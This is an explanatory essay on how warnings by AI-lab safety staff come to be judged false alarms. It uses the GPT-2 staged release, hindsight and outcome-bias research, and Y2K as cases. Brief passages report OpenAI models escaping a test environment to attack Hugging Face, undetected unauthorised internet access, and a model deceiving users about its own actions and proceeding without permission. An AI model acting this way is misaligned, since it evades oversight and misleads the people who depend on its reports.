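# False alarms and the credibility of safety staff inside AI labs

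## Warnings inside an AI lab and how they can turn out

A false alarm is a warning about a danger that did not exist. Safety staff at AI companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic work to find, measure or reduce the dangers of the models their colleagues build, and they advise on training and release. They sometimes warn that a model may cause a particular harm. If the harm does not appear, colleagues may remember the warning as a false alarm, even if the danger was real, and may take the next warning less seriously. Researchers who study disaster warnings call this weaker response the cry-wolf effect. Models grow more capable every year, so a company that got used to dismissing warnings about weak models could also dismiss a well-founded warning about a strong one.

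### Who warns and who decides

In 2023, the first version of OpenAI's safety rules assigned its Preparedness team to research, test, monitor and forecast the risks of the company's models, and to send regular reports with recommendations to a Safety Advisory Group that drew on expertise from across the company. Accounts differ on who does this work now. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites both a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July 2026 and the company's denial. In ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026), a spokesperson said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

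Safety staff mostly advise, whatever team they are on. Under OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group recommends what safeguards a model needs, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. According to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*, the leadership also briefs this committee on the safety tests of major releases. A warning that takes this route therefore reaches the board through the same executives who may already have rejected it. Staff sometimes go to the board themselves. Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) reports that employees took complaints about the company's security practices to top leaders and to the board, and that some had begun raising such concerns internally before ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

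Anthropic's formal process is different, but the result is similar. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in-house experts assess the dangers of the company's models and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues check for flaws. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training or release. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, learn of the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other developers' models make Anthropic's own contribution to the danger relatively small. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* also notes this exception.

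Anthropic's policy gives staff a second channel, through which they can report a suspected breach of the policy, anonymously if they like. The company promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. The channel is for breaches, so a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous even though everyone has followed the rules has to win the argument over the Risk Report instead. The outcome of that argument depends heavily on credibility, the weight that decision-makers give to a warning because of who gives it.

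### What a warning asks for

The mildest warnings ask for more safeguards while work continues. Two OpenAI employees sent e-mails of this kind in 2026, according to a New York Times article that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*. They thought the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. A request for delay goes further because it puts a release date at risk.

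Other warnings concern who should be allowed to use a model. In November 2026 the news site Axios, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the debates, reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some unreleased models too dangerous to release. According to Daily Sabah's summary, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, people inside the labs were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, and some wanted training to stop. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face described below gives that reply some support, because it came from models under test, one of which had not been released.

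In a precautionary designation, staff or executives treat a model as having reached a danger threshold because they cannot rule it out, and the company's own rules then require the safeguards for that threshold. OpenAI did this on August 7, 2026 with a model called Astra, which it thought might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking skill. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that, in response to both this designation and the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, kept its largest planned run on hold, and left a significant number of Astra jobs paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI said the stricter standards caused significant costs and delays to its research, and the extra monitoring added about 20 percent to the computing it covered.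 This burden falls on colleagues, which is one reason they care afterwards whether the danger was real.

Last, someone can refuse to sign off. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before public release. A reviewer who withholds approval has to show only that the evidence of safety falls short, not that the model will do harm. The closest public case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the company dropped the release over concerns its researchers had raised in testing. Jain told him that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it continued with tasks without asking the user's permission.

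### The four outcomes

Any of these warnings can meet a real danger or an imaginary one, and so can silence. That gives four outcomes.

| | The danger was there | The danger was not there |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Correct warning: OpenAI's finding of August 2026 that Astra might be a Critical hacking risk | False alarm: the usual example is GPT-2, the text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019 for fear of misuse |
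| **Silence** | Miss: the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face in July 2026, where executives had set warnings aside | Correct silence: Google's language model BERT, released in full in 2018 without a public alarm |

The Astra case looks the clearest. Less than a month after the first finding, OpenAI concluded from further tests, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the Critical threshold. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. But OpenAI ran the tests itself, and they confirmed only an ability. Someone who counts only actual damage could put the same warning in the next column of the table, because no catastrophe has occurred. A warning has to specify the harm it predicts before anyone can place it in the table.

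This section classifies the warning about GPT-2 as a false alarm because it has that reputation, which may not be deserved. "Perceived false alarm" is the safer term for a warning that colleagues have come to regard as false.

A "miss" can be a danger that nobody warned about or one that somebody warned about in vain. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Employees had e-mailed executives about poor monitoring months earlier. According to the article in DT Next, the executives answered that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The company maintains that it took such reports seriously. This counts as a correct warning by the employees and a miss by the company. Nobody can be sure that better monitoring would have stopped the attack, but OpenAI later concluded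 that it should not rely on sealed test environments alone and extended monitoring to every internal use in which a model has tools, so the employees had at least complained about the right problem. When OpenAI reviewed its records that September, it also found misses of the first kind, other cases of unauthorised internet access that it had not detected at the time.

Correct silence, where safety staff raise no alarm and no harm follows, is probably the most common outcome, but it is uneventful and hardly anyone records it. Nobody has traced a disaster to BERT, and what Google's staff said about it in private is unknown. This lack of records affects the reputation of safety staff, because people remember a false alarm but have no reason to remember the dozens of models that the same staff let through without a warning.

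### Lying, error and precaution

In the fable attributed to Aesop, a shepherd boy shouts that a wolf is after the sheep when he knows there is none, and laughs at the villagers who come running. Later a real wolf appears and he shouts again, but they stay home. The phrase "crying wolf" comes from this story, and people now apply it to almost any warning about something that then doesn't happen, though most such warnings have little in common with the boy's.

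The boy who cried wolf lied. If he had instead mistaken a large dog at dusk for a wolf, the villagers would have had reason to doubt his eyesight but not his honesty. A tester in a lab makes a similar mistake by crediting a model with an attack that works only because the test network was too simple. This is an error of skill, which a better test can correct.

Now suppose he heard something moving in the trees, thought there was a one-in-ten chance it was a wolf, said so, and asked the village to bring the sheep in for the night. No wolf came. If one night's trouble is small compared with the loss of a flock, he was right to ask. He would still have been right after many quiet nights, because if he judged the odds correctly, there would be no wolf nine times in ten. In the table this counts as a false alarm like the other two, but it gives the villagers no reason to trust him less.

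So the same outcome can follow from bad faith, a mistake or good judgement. Telling these apart requires knowing what the warner believed at the time and how likely they said the danger was. OpenAI first said that Astra *might* reach the Critical level. That statement would still have been defensible if the later tests had gone the other way.

No outcome can refute a warning that a model "might" be dangerous, so a team that said this about every model would never be wrong and would soon be useless. Precaution is therefore a defence only for people who give a rough probability or name a result that would change their minds. Exaggeration is a subtler problem, somewhere between precaution and lying. A researcher who privately puts a danger at one in ten, but thinks executives act only on near-certainties, has a motive to sound nearly certain. If the danger then does not materialise, colleagues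 will have caught the researcher exaggerating, even if it was for a good cause.

### Credibility inside the lab and outside it

The discussion so far concerns the credibility of safety staff with executives and colleagues. This is easy to confuse with a company's credibility with the public because the same events affect both. When the Axios report appeared, Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic, OpenAI Insiders Insist They’ve Built Something So Dangerous They Can’t Control* (2026), an openly partisan piece, called it "AI FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt, a stock phrase for scare talk with a motive) and added in its headline that the insiders want "everyone leashed". This is closer to an accusation of bad faith than of error, but one outlet's reaction doesn't show what the public thinks.

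Two months before that article, however, OpenAI had abandoned a release because its own researchers objected.

Public disbelief could still affect opinion inside the company. If a warning brings mockery on the company, executives and engineers may become less patient with the people who gave it. Investors may react too. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* cited a Yahoo Finance report that Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price in premarket trading on the day of the Axios story. Nothing shows that the story caused the fall, but the managers of a listed company have reason to wonder whether it did. Public belief can also strengthen the staff's position. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, for example, responded to the same story by calling for the public to hear from the employees directly. These effects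 on people inside a company are conjecture, and nobody appears to have measured them.

### The chain from one warning to the next

The fear that false alarms will wear out the credibility of safety staff is really a claim about five events in a row:

1. Safety staff warn that a model may cause a stated harm.
2. Nothing visible happens.
3. Colleagues judge the warning to have been false.
4. The people who gave it lose standing.
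5. Decision-makers discount a later warning because of that loss.

A warning followed by no visible harm was not necessarily a false alarm. The precaution may have worked, or the harm may have happened unnoticed, like the internet access that OpenAI discovered only in retrospect. Colleagues may also decide that the warning was reasonable given the evidence at the time, in which case they have no reason to think less of the person who raised it.

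Loss of standing is hard to observe, and staff changes can be a misleading sign of it, as the dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team shows. The Financial Times reported that several people in safety and related posts had recently left, including the safety leader Johannes Heidecke. ETV Bharat listed in the same article a departing chief revenue officer, a former chief operating officer and other senior figures who had left or changed jobs. When so many people are moving, a safety leader's exit is poor evidence that anyone had stopped believing him.

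Most of the difficulty lies in the fifth step, which makes a causal claim. Companies have other reasons to ignore a warning. In the 2026 e-mail exchange, executives cited the release schedule. Some of the employees in the Reuters report came to think that management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Neither account mentions an earlier false alarm, and a company under that much pressure might have ignored a warning even from someone whose earlier warnings had all been right. An ignored warning is therefore weak evidence for the cry-wolf effect. Stronger evidence would be a decision-maker citing an old false alarm as a reason to doubt a new warning, or executives taking a warning less seriously when it comes from a team with a past false alarm than when a similar, equally well-supported warning comes from a team without one.

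## The GPT-2 staged release and its later reputation

GPT-2 is the usual example of a false alarm. OpenAI announced it on February 14, 2019, but did not publish the full model until that November. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given an opening line, it could continue in the same style for several paragraphs. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. Its predecessor had less than a tenth as many.

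### The warning of February 2019

In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI warned that people might use language models to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, flood social media with abusive or fake posts, or produce spam and phishing messages, which trick readers into handing over passwords or money. Propagandists and fraudsters could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that a machine that writes passable text would let them do it far more cheaply.

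OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model, the training data and the training code. It published a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It also let selected news outlets try a demo of the full model, as Nolan recounts in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025), so some reporters could use it before most researchers could.

OpenAI hedged the warning heavily. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It admitted that the model sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and that even on familiar topics only about half the samples were reasonable. It also expected that other researchers could build the same thing, and hoped only that a delay would limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion. It gave no probability or date for any of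 the misuses it warned about, which made the warning's accuracy very hard to judge later.

The announcement credits seven people, including Alec Radford and Jeffrey Wu, who worked on the model, and Jack Clark and Miles Brundage, who worked on policy. Nothing in the public record suggests a conflict between safety staff and their colleagues. The company itself issued the warning about its own product and acted on it. The GPT-2 case therefore can't show how executives treat unwelcome warnings, though it can show what happens to the reputation of a warning they accepted.

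### Four sizes in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, and did not say that larger versions would follow. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, in an update to the announcement, which MIT Technology Review later described as a revision of the company's stance. From then on OpenAI released progressively larger versions of the model.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | OpenAI's reasoning |
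|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Researchers can experiment with a much weaker model |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Riskier than the first but well short of the full model, and many others could already train one like it |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Public use and partners' research will inform the decision on the full model |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | No strong evidence of misuse, and text only slightly more convincing than the previous size |

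OpenAI at first gave the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million, so both sets of figures are in circulation.

OpenAI's report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the two largest versions privately with partners in AI and security research, so that outsiders could look for dangers in the full model before the public had it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a survey of large AI models, says the staged release was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse, and let society get used to such models.

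A staged release works as a safeguard only if something could stop it. In making its May decision, OpenAI considered how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, how soon others would publish something similar, and what misuse it could see or infer. In August it added that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, could still change its plan for the full model. It never said how much misuse would change the plan. It also couldn't recall models that people had already downloaded, so it could only withhold the next size.

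By November the purpose of the delay had also changed. Other developers had published larger language models since August, so holding GPT-2 back protected little. OpenAI explained that it had kept to the original schedule anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release. Because at least part of the last delay served that purpose, the full nine months should not be taken as a measure of how dangerous OpenAI thought the model was.

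### What researchers learned in the meantime

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed text written by GPT-2. In one experiment, described in *Foreign Affairs*, 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles. OpenAI noted that a person had generated the samples and picked which ones to show, to imitate how a disinformation team would work. That is a sensible way to test the threat, but it doesn't show how convincing GPT-2's articles were without this selection.

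For the final decision, the Cornell team had people rate the credibility of output from three model sizes on a scale up to 10. OpenAI reported averages of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million model and 6.91 for the full one. The first increase in size added 0.65 points and the second only 0.19, and OpenAI took the small second gain as a reason to publish. OpenAI was comparing the full model with the version already public, a test that gets easier to pass with each stage of a staged release. The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the 355-million version. The scores also don't measure whether an article changed anyone's mind or whether anyone would bother to spread it.

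Detection was a weak point. If software could reliably spot machine-written text, websites could filter it out and the danger would shrink. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 percent of the full model's text, but that rate is too low when machine-written posts are rare. Suppose that one in a hundred posts on a website is machine-written, and that the detector classifies both kinds correctly 95 percent of the time. Out of 10,000 posts, it would catch 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about five out of six flags would be wrong. In August OpenAI had estimated that a usable system would need an accuracy of 99.9 percent or more. At 99.9 percent, the detector would wrongly flag about ten posts and correctly flag about a hundred.

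Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies tested whether extremists could use GPT-2 to write propaganda. They fine-tuned the model, training it a little further on selected material, for four ideologies: white supremacy, jihadist Islamism, Marxism and anarchism. The resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda for each. This showed that an extremist group with some technical skill could do the same, but not that any group had, or that the propaganda would have been better than what such groups write themselves.

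Outsiders reproduced the model, as OpenAI had expected. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so, though none had published a full-size version. Some of the restraint was deliberate. Hugging Face decided against releasing the large GPT-2 model, and a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the largest versions of its own text generator, GROVER. A start-up called AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its model, saying that this matched what was already public. Nvidia, however, trained a GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters that summer. OpenAI's delay worked for only months, and it lasted that long partly because others cooperated.

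In November, OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found people discussing GPT-2 as a tool for spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for this and no actual cases. This finding did more than any other to give the warning its reputation, but it covered only the three smaller versions, which were all the public had had until that day. Misuse would also have been hard to detect, because spam doesn't show which program wrote it and the best detector available was too inaccurate to search for it at scale. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

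### The argument in 2019

According to Howard (2019), *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, most of the public reaction in February was amazement and concern, but academics working on language processing were largely hostile. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI's only reason to withhold it was to attract press coverage. Nolan likewise recalls critics who thought the claims of danger were overblown or disingenuous. No evidence of bad faith has emerged. The hedging in the announcement is some evidence against it, though the demo for journalists made OpenAI look worse.

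The critics did not all agree. The online magazine The Gradient ran an open letter asking for the full model because the technology was too important to hold back, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (2025). Anyone who thought GPT-2 was a major advance had to take its possible misuses more seriously than a critic who found it unremarkable and so had little reason to mind its absence.

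A better objection was that nobody outside OpenAI could check its claims. VentureBeat pointed out at the time that without the full model, other researchers could not completely verify or replicate the results. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected to how OpenAI had withheld the model, though it took no position on whether withholding it was correct. It saw a risk in hinting at dangers without supporting evidence. Later events supported this criticism. OpenAI had asked people to accept a danger on its authority, and when the danger failed to appear, they had no published estimate or test result to go back to and remembered only that the company had sounded worried. Much of the useful evidence, including the Cornell scores and the Middlebury experiment, came out months after people had formed their opinions.

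OpenAI had defenders too. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, also published in The Gradient, argued that fake media had never been so easy to make, that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth, and that AI research could only continue sustainably if developers considered how others might misuse their models. Support from security researchers is harder to document. Brundage wrote in 2025 that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for its caution, but the claim rests on his word. It is plausible, because people in that field are used to delaying publication. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often tells the maker first and waits for a fix before describing it in public. A text generator can't be fixed in the same way, so OpenAI could only use the extra months to study the model, work on detectors and tell people what was coming.

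### Verdicts from 2024 and 2025

Clark, one of the seven people credited with the announcement, had moved to Anthropic by the time he reconsidered it in an essay five years later. Willison (2024) quotes the central passage in *GPT-2 five years later*. Clark still believes that harms forecast by people with a good understanding of the technology will happen at some point. But he thinks these forecasters have "a poor record" of predicting the timing, scale and severity of the harms. He compares them to a trader who is right about where the market is heading but runs out of money before it gets there. He considers this a big problem for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy today.

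Clark is criticizing a warning he helped issue, so his criticism is more persuasive than the same points from an opponent. It applies mainly to laws, because governments rarely give up a power once they have it, whereas a company can end a delay whenever it likes, as OpenAI did. He still supports the announcement's least dramatic recommendation, that governments should monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society. He does not say in this passage that OpenAI should have published everything in February 2019. Willison adds that the field had moved so far by the time Clark wrote this that anyone could train a GPT-2-class model from scratch for around $20.

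OpenAI gave its own view of the release in early March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company wrote that it used to expect artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can do any mental task a person can, to arrive in a single jump. In that case, developers could prepare only by practicing on weaker systems, and would have to treat these with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", as OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expects gradual progress, and thinks the way to make the next system safe is to release the current one and learn from it.

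Early readers saw a harsher sentence. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, copied the passage into *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, and in his copy the caution is "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power. Brundage used the same word when he criticised the document on X. Nolan quoted "outsized" on March 7, so OpenAI evidently changed the wording within days. The change matters because "disproportionate" means the caution was excessive, while "outsized" means only that it was large. OpenAI also inserted "initially" before "didn't release the model", which at least hints that a release followed. It is unclear whether Brundage's complaint prompted the changes. An unrelated sentence about social tensions also differs between the two versions, so someone may simply have been polishing the text.

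Brundage had been OpenAI's head of policy research and had left the company by then. His first point was that OpenAI had published GPT-2 incrementally and shared what it learned at each step, which made the episode "100% consistent" with the gradual approach that the company now presented as a replacement for it. He is right about what happened, but OpenAI had not announced incremental release as a plan in February, so the consistency is partly a result of the revision in May. Later accounts tend to omit the staging. The TechCrunch story, for instance, reports that OpenAI released a partial version six months after the unveiling, and leaves out the models released in February and May.

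He also denied that anyone had based the caution on a belief in sudden jumps. The 2019 announcement mostly supports him, since it is about fake news and spam and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence. But OpenAI did describe the decision at the time as practice. It expected safety concerns to reduce its publishing in future, and it wanted a case the field could learn from. A company might want such practice whether it expects progress to be sudden or smooth, so the 2025 account is right that GPT-2 was partly a rehearsal but probably wrong about why.

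He next asked what evidence there was that the caution had been disproportionate given what people knew beforehand, though he granted that an immediate full release would probably have been fine. He was accusing OpenAI of outcome bias, which is judging a decision by its outcome instead of by what was known when it was made. OpenAI's document contains no evidence on this question. In it, OpenAI compares the caution with the model's "apparent power" without saying how powerful the model appeared in February 2019, when its own staff considered the samples unprecedented.

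Brundage worried most about how the company might use the story. He thought it set up a burden of proof under which "concerns are alarmist" and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies a delay. The document contains no such rule, and elsewhere in it OpenAI promises to act before risks fully materialise, even when they are not yet causing harm. Brundage was inferring a tendency from the passage, but he had worked on the company's release decisions and so had more basis than most for guessing how colleagues would read it. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's request for comment.

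Mowshowitz agrees with OpenAI that releasing models step by step is generally useful, and argues that GPT-2 is a good example. In 2019 the critics wanted the full model at once, as a free download, when its abilities were new and nobody understood what the effects might be. There turned out to be none, but people could only find that out safely by going slowly. "The concerns look silly now, but that's hindsight," he writes. He is less convincing when he credits the staged release with an off switch, because the published versions had none. His larger worry is that a company that remembers GPT-2 chiefly as an embarrassment is likely to respond only to harm it can already observe, which will be too late if the abilities of AI systems grow exponentially.

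Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that learning from releases works best when they are frequent and each changes little, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would fit that description. GPT-2 was also a large change, with more than ten times the parameters and training data of the model before it.

Staged release has kept a better reputation than the warning that prompted it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some researchers still recommend it and describes how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through its own servers, and the model leaked 12 days later.

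### Which parts were wrong, early or untested

The implied claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release was probably wrong. The full model has been public since November 2019, and even people who defend the delay concede that little or nothing came of its release. OpenAI overestimated how soon text of this quality would be useful to fraudsters and propagandists, or at least thought the possibility serious enough to act on. In Clark's terms, it misjudged timing and severity. That error should count against the forecast, but it did little harm because outsiders had a smaller version from the first day and the full model within nine months.

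OpenAI's 2019 warning anticipated kinds of misuse that the company now treats as real. OpenAI later called its caution outsized, but in the same document it listed phishing, scams and personalised propaganda among the misuses of AI that concern it today, and these closely resemble items on its 2019 list. The document doesn't show how much damage such misuse has done. OpenAI also predicted in 2019 that generated text would get harder to detect as models grew, and in its own tests it had already found text from the larger versions harder to classify.

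Nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published the full GPT-2 model in February 2019. Its release that November seemed to do no harm, so an earlier release is unlikely to have been disastrous. But by November people had been hearing about machine-written text for nine months, a detector was available, and anyone who wanted a larger model could get one elsewhere. Nobody can say whether the delay prevented any harm either, because a few spammers who lost interest while waiting would have left no trace. The Middlebury experiment showed that extremists could have fine-tuned GPT-2 to write their propaganda, but not whether any did, and the detectors of the time would probably have missed it.

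## How a warning comes to be judged false afterwards

People call a warning false for several reasons, most of which came up in the dispute over GPT-2. They may mean that nobody sensible would have worried, that the harm never happened or came only years later, that the warning was too vague to check, or that the company wanted publicity. None of these complaints proves that the danger was imaginary.

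### Knowing how things turned out

Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested how knowing an outcome changes people's sense of how likely it was. Students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence saying which outcome had occurred, and each of these groups was given a different outcome. Students who were not told the result gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 percent. In all 24 comparisons of this kind, students who were told an outcome had occurred gave it a higher probability than those who were told nothing, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

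He then asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and the gap shrank only to 9.2 points. In a third experiment, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and the gap was still 8.7 points. If people in an AI lab behave the same way, then after a harmless release they will think it was obvious all along that it would be harmless, and a colleague who had put the danger at one in ten will seem to have panicked.

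FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online record of replications, lists one successful attempt to repeat this work and two failures. Chen, Kwan and colleagues' *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), the success, repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025) repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference. The other failure, from 2024, also looked for a link with depressive symptoms, so the two may belong to one project. Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites many later studies that found the bias outside his original passages. He also concludes that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, though helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might.

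Miles Brundage accused OpenAI of outcome bias over GPT-2. Unlike hindsight bias, which distorts the odds people remember, outcome bias operates even when people know the odds exactly. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but kills 8 percent of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died. When the researchers asked eight of the students afterwards whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but those seven had also shown the bias.

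Another of their experiments is closer to a false alarm because it included people who chose the safe option. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80 percent chance of $300, and he would learn the gamble's outcome either way. When he took the $200, participants rated his decision 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if the gamble would have lost, but only 9.3 if it would have won, even though the odds were the same. A company that delays a model and later learns that an immediate release would have been fine is like the man who learned that he would have won the $300.

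Baron and Hershey also tested trust by asking 111 students to imagine a classmate who twice chose a deck of cards for them both, and to say how willing they would be to let the classmate choose again. In one version, the classmate began with a deck of unknown composition and then switched to an ordinary one. When both draws won, 13 students became more willing and one less willing, but when both lost, three became more willing and 12 less. Yet the classmate who lost had chosen better, because losing the first draw was a better reason to abandon the unknown deck than winning it.

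This research has held up better than Fischhoff's original experiments. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave the heart operation scenario to 692 people online, each of whom saw only one outcome. They rated the decision 1.78 on average after a success and 0.68 after a failure. Unlike the students in 1988, most participants thought outcomes should count. But the 44 who thought they should not still gave higher ratings after a success.

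Baron and Hershey grant that an outcome can be fair evidence about a decision when the person judging it doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. An executive who never saw the tests behind a warning can therefore treat a harmless release as a hint that the tests were weak, though one who did see them has much less excuse. Either way, the harmless release doesn't show that the warning was unreasonable when staff gave it.

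### When the precaution worked

A correct warning can also look false because people acted on it. In the decades before 2000, many programs stored years as two digits, so a computer might mistake 2000 for 1900. Engineers warned that payrolls, bank records and control systems could fail. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs. When January 1, 2000 passed with few serious failures, many people decided that the warnings had been a false alarm.

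The Y2K fault was real. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of its tills because they crashed when customers paid with cards that expired in 2000. After the date change, a computer in Sheffield, England, got the ages of about 150 pregnant women wrong and so miscalculated their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Nobody can say how many failures the repairs prevented, because nobody could observe the same date change without them.

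Nobody can observe what would have happened without the Y2K repairs, so the best available evidence comes from countries that did less. Italy and Russia spent relatively little and had few failures, which sceptics take as proof that richer countries wasted their money. But Italy and Russia relied less on computers and used foreign software that its makers had already fixed. The repairs to the most important systems probably prevented serious trouble, and much of the other spending was probably unnecessary, but the comparison is too rough to show how much.

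Baron and Hershey could tell people what a rejected gamble would have paid, but they point out that doctors usually can't know how a rejected treatment would have turned out. Likewise, a lab that delays or restricts a model usually can't know what would have happened without the delay or restriction.

The more effective a precaution is, the less the absence of harm afterwards shows about whether the warning was false. Suppose colleagues think a danger has a 50 percent chance of being real, and that a real one would cause visible harm 80 percent of the time if nobody acted. If nobody acts and no harm appears, the probability that the danger was real falls to about 17 percent. If the company instead takes a precaution that prevents 90 percent of such harms, and no harm appears, the probability falls only to about 48 percent.

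When nothing bad happens after a baseless warning, whoever gave it can always claim that the precautions worked. That claim is credible when there is independent evidence of the danger. For the year-2000 bug, engineers could find the two-digit dates in the code, and some unrepaired machines did fail. For an AI model, testers can switch off the safeguards in a secure setting and see what the model does.

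### Early or false

Some dangers are real but arrive with a later system. In *2023*, Dean recalls that he and his colleagues tried GPT-2 on basic classification tasks for policy research, and it failed. By 2023 such tasks were trivial for language models. Anyone who had warned in 2019 that this software would soon threaten the jobs of research assistants would have looked wrong for several years, but much less wrong by 2023.

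Whether a warning like that was false depends on what it was about. If safety staff say that a particular model will help fraudsters and it doesn't, they were wrong, even if its successor does. If they say that models of this kind will help fraudsters once they improve, they may only have been early. Being early still hurts them, as Jack Clark's comparison with the trader who runs out of money illustrates. They could also claim to be early indefinitely, since nobody can rule out that a danger will come eventually. People deserve credit for an early warning only if the harm later happens in roughly the way they described, and within a period they would have accepted when they gave it.

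Sceptics' verdicts can also go out of date, so anyone who finds one model harmless has to look again when a more capable one appears. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the blogger Scott Alexander accuses the psychologist Steven Pinker of finding it implausible that AI would get any more intelligent each time a new GPT model has appeared since about GPT-2. This is an opponent's summary, and Pinker might well dispute it.

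Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* points out that people have predicted human extinction from AI for years, and mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The lack of a catastrophe since then is evidence against predictions that one would have happened by now, but only weak evidence against predictions that the danger would come from machines far more capable than those of 2014.

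### Warnings that nobody can check

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, supported him and estimated the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 percent. Coxon's statement has a date, but the word "could" makes it hard to refute. Hubinger's is about as specific as such warnings get, because it gives a harm, a period and a minimum probability. Yet he won't have been proved wrong if humanity survives to 2036, because his estimate allows up to a 90 percent chance of survival.

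Fischhoff noticed that it is hard to judge a probability estimate from a single event. Suppose someone claims that the chance of nuclear war in the 1960s was 7 percent, or 98.6 percent. Nobody can prove either figure wrong, because the absence of a war refutes only an estimate of 100 percent. A single probability is therefore little evidence of a forecaster's judgement, and people can assess that judgement properly only with a written record of many forecasts.

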